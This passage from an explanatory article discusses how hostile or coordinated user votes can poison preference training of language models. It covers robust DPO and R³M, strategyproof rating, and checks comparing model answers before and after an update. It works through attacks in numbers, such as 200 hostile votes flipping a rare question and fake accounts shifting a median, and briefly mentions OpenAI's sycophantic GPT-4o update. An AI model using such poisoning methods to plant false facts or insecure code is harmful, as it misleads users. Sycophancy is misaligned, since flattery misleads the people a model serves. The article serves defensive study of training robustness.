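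Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train a small language model to write positive film reviews, and reversed each label with a probability of 40 per cent. Another model scored the reviews for positive sentiment. With the corrupted labels, the robust method averaged 0.99 and ordinary DPO averaged 0.88. Ordinary DPO trained on clean labels also averaged 0.99.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, don't require the errors to be random. Their method, R³M, adds a separate correction *δ* for every comparison to the Bradley–Terry formula:

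$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + \delta)$$

If a label strongly contradicts the reward model, the correction *δ* can account for it, so the scores don't have to. A penalty *λ* on the size of the corrections keeps most of them at zero. The update formula implies that *λ* also limits how hard any one comparison can push the scores. If *λ* is 0.3, for example, even the most surprising label has at most 30 per cent of its full force.

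R³M adds negligible computation. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned reward approaches the true one as the data grow, provided that the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the total. They also used R³M to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and a judge model rated its dialogue and summaries above those from ordinary DPO. This was also true when the researchers reversed some labels at random.

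A fixed group of 200 hostile votes would satisfy the condition in their proof, but the proof limits only the average error, weighted toward common comparisons, so the reward can still be badly wrong on a question that few people ask. Yan and Van Roy's bound similarly allows large errors on individual products. They chose an average because a recommender doesn't know how many manipulators it faces or what they want, but they acknowledge that the worst error might be a better measure if one manipulator were attacking one product.

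Both training methods can even make an attack on a rare question more effective. The next table shows them applied to the earlier example, with the question fitted separately, *ε* set to 5 per cent and *λ* set to 0.3. A positive margin favours A, and a negative one favours B.

| Method | Margin before attack (90 to 10) | Margin after attack (90 to 210) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 2.20 | −0.85 |
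| Chowdhury and colleagues | 2.83 | −0.96 |
| R³M | 3.37 | −1.91 |

Each method treats some of the minority's votes as errors, so once attackers outnumber honest voters on a question, it discounts honest votes. A real reward model might do better, because honest votes on related questions could make the hostile ones look implausible. The experiments used random errors and simulated lapses of judgement, so they don't show how often this would happen in a coordinated attack.

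Later work has the same limitation or uses simpler models. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a version of DPO that allows for uncertainty about people's preferences, and reports that it handled noisy data better than existing versions. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) comes closer to studying a deliberate attack. It calculates a provable limit on the damage from an attacker who adapts during training, and applies this method to helpfulness ratings, but its reward model is only a weighted sum of text features.

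### Raters who exaggerate

Genuine raters can also distort a model by misreporting what they want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with an example of two raters and two responses. In the version used here, the responses differ in brevity and warmth. Rater 1 values only brevity, Rater 2 values only warmth, and the developer picks the response with the higher total value to both raters.

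| | Brevity | Warmth | Total if both are honest | Total if Rater 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Response B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Rater 1 falsely claims to dislike warmth as much as Rater 2 likes it. The two opinions cancel out, so the developer picks B. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and Rater 2 loses everything.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* raters and no further assumptions, a strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction (1 per cent with 100 raters). The proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options.

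One proposed method is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each rater values each quality and takes the median for every quality. Suppose five raters give warmth weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the last rater claims 5.6 instead, the average rises from 0.4 to 1.4, but the median stays at 0.4. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method considers a range of plausible medians and chooses the model with the best worst-case result across that range.

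The guarantee assumes that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known qualities and that the model can vary each quality independently. If there are *d* qualities and each rater judges *n* pairs, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*). Caution and the use of medians have a cost, since the resulting model can fall short of the best one by an amount of the order

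$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The shortfall disappears only if many raters each judge a very large number of pairs. This suits paid raters better than chatbot users, who may vote once or twice. The guarantee also covers only one person acting alone. If an attacker adds five fake accounts to the five honest raters, and each fake account claims a weight of 5.6, the median jumps to 3.1. Operators would still need to limit fake accounts, and a large enough coalition of real people could move the median too.

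### Comparing answers before and after an update

A developer can also look for the effects of an attack in the new model. General tests are of little use for this, since the attacks Hillel and colleagues tried barely changed the model's score on one such test.

A useful comparison of the old and new models has to include the subject under attack. The developer doesn't know which subject that is, but the attacker voted on it, so it will be in the voting record. The developer could list every subject in that record, ask both models plain questions about each one, and examine the largest changes, starting with subjects that had few voters. This resembles Williams's control charts for films.

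One answer per question might not be enough. In the heaviest attack that Hillel and colleagues tried, only 16 per cent of the model's open-ended answers repeated the invented facts. At that rate, ten answers would include at least one false one with a probability of

$$1 - 0.84^{10} \approx 83\%$$

Reviewers would still have to pick out the harmful changes from many harmless ones, because insecure code can work perfectly well and an update is supposed to change some answers. Another language model could do this more cheaply but might miss errors that are hard for models to spot.

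### What a developer loses by ignoring votes

The surest protection against hostile votes is to ignore user votes and rely on paid raters or language-model judges instead. The September 2026 preprint by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggests this would discard information that is hard to replace. In real conversations where a user had pointed out a problem, a strong model fixed it in 70 per cent of cases without seeing the user's comment and 89 per cent with it. For a smaller model, the figures were 26 and 53 per cent.

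Here too, a language-model judge often missed the benefit of feedback. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34 per cent of the time for the strong model and 54 per cent for the smaller one. It tended to favour changes in style over corrections of substance.

These results are weaker evidence about thumbs votes, because most of the feedback came as written comments. In a separate test on deliberately damaged answers, the researchers told the models only that something was wrong, which is close to a thumbs-down. The strong model's success rate rose from 86.3 to 89.7 per cent and the smaller one's from 49.2 to 59.5 per cent. The models used the feedback only to revise one response and were not trained on it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect training to show the same benefit but did not test this. Their automatic check of whether a problem had been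 fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations.

A developer could keep some of the benefit of user votes by using them to find problems but not to decide the answer. If many users gave thumbs-down votes to answers on one subject, trusted raters would review those answers, and the model would learn from the raters' judgements. A hostile group could waste the raters' time but could not directly choose what the model says. The developer would lose corrections that the raters could not verify. It would also have to keep votes from deciding which version of the model to release, since OpenAI relied partly on users' reactions when it tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

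### When the voters are real

Suppose 500 members of a patients' group dislike how a chatbot describes their illness. They agree to ask about it and to upvote answers that use the wording they prefer. Each member has one account and votes once, so a cap on votes per account has no effect. A detector that looks for coordinated groups might find them easily, but the developer would still have to decide whether to count their votes. Developers of recommenders face the same question when fans coordinate their playlists.

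One view is that this is manipulation, because the developer treats votes as a sample of what users want, and votes prompted by a campaign distort that sample. Most people who ask about the illness may never vote, yet they will all get the group's preferred wording without knowing why. The objection is stronger if members vote strategically, for example by upvoting an answer they consider too extreme to pull the model further in their direction.

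The opposing view is that organised voting is legitimate influence. People with a shared interest organise petitions and election campaigns, and few would call those fraudulent. The patients may also know more about living with the illness than the company's raters do. If the developer discards their votes because they talked to each other, the decision is left to the developer and whoever happens to click a button. Votes from unorganised users are also a poor sample, since only about one in 1,000 of Meta's chatbot responses received a heart.

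Much of the disagreement is about what votes are for. If they are meant to measure what users in general prefer, the developer can ask a random sample to rate responses instead of waiting for volunteers. When the group makes up 500 of a million users, a sample of 10,000 would include about five of them. The developer could also choose the prompts, so voters no longer decide which subjects to rate. But if votes are also a way to report mistakes, this design would silence the patients even when they are right.

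How much votes should count also depends on the subject. Popularity is a reasonable guide to whether answers should be shorter, but not to whether code is secure, even when every upvote is sincere. The patients' request falls between these cases because the wording has to be medically accurate but also affects how people feel about being described. A strategic voter and a sincere one can leave the same record, so neither a detector nor a robust training method can settle the matter from votes alone. Someone at the company would have to read what the patients are asking for and decide whether other users should get the same answer.
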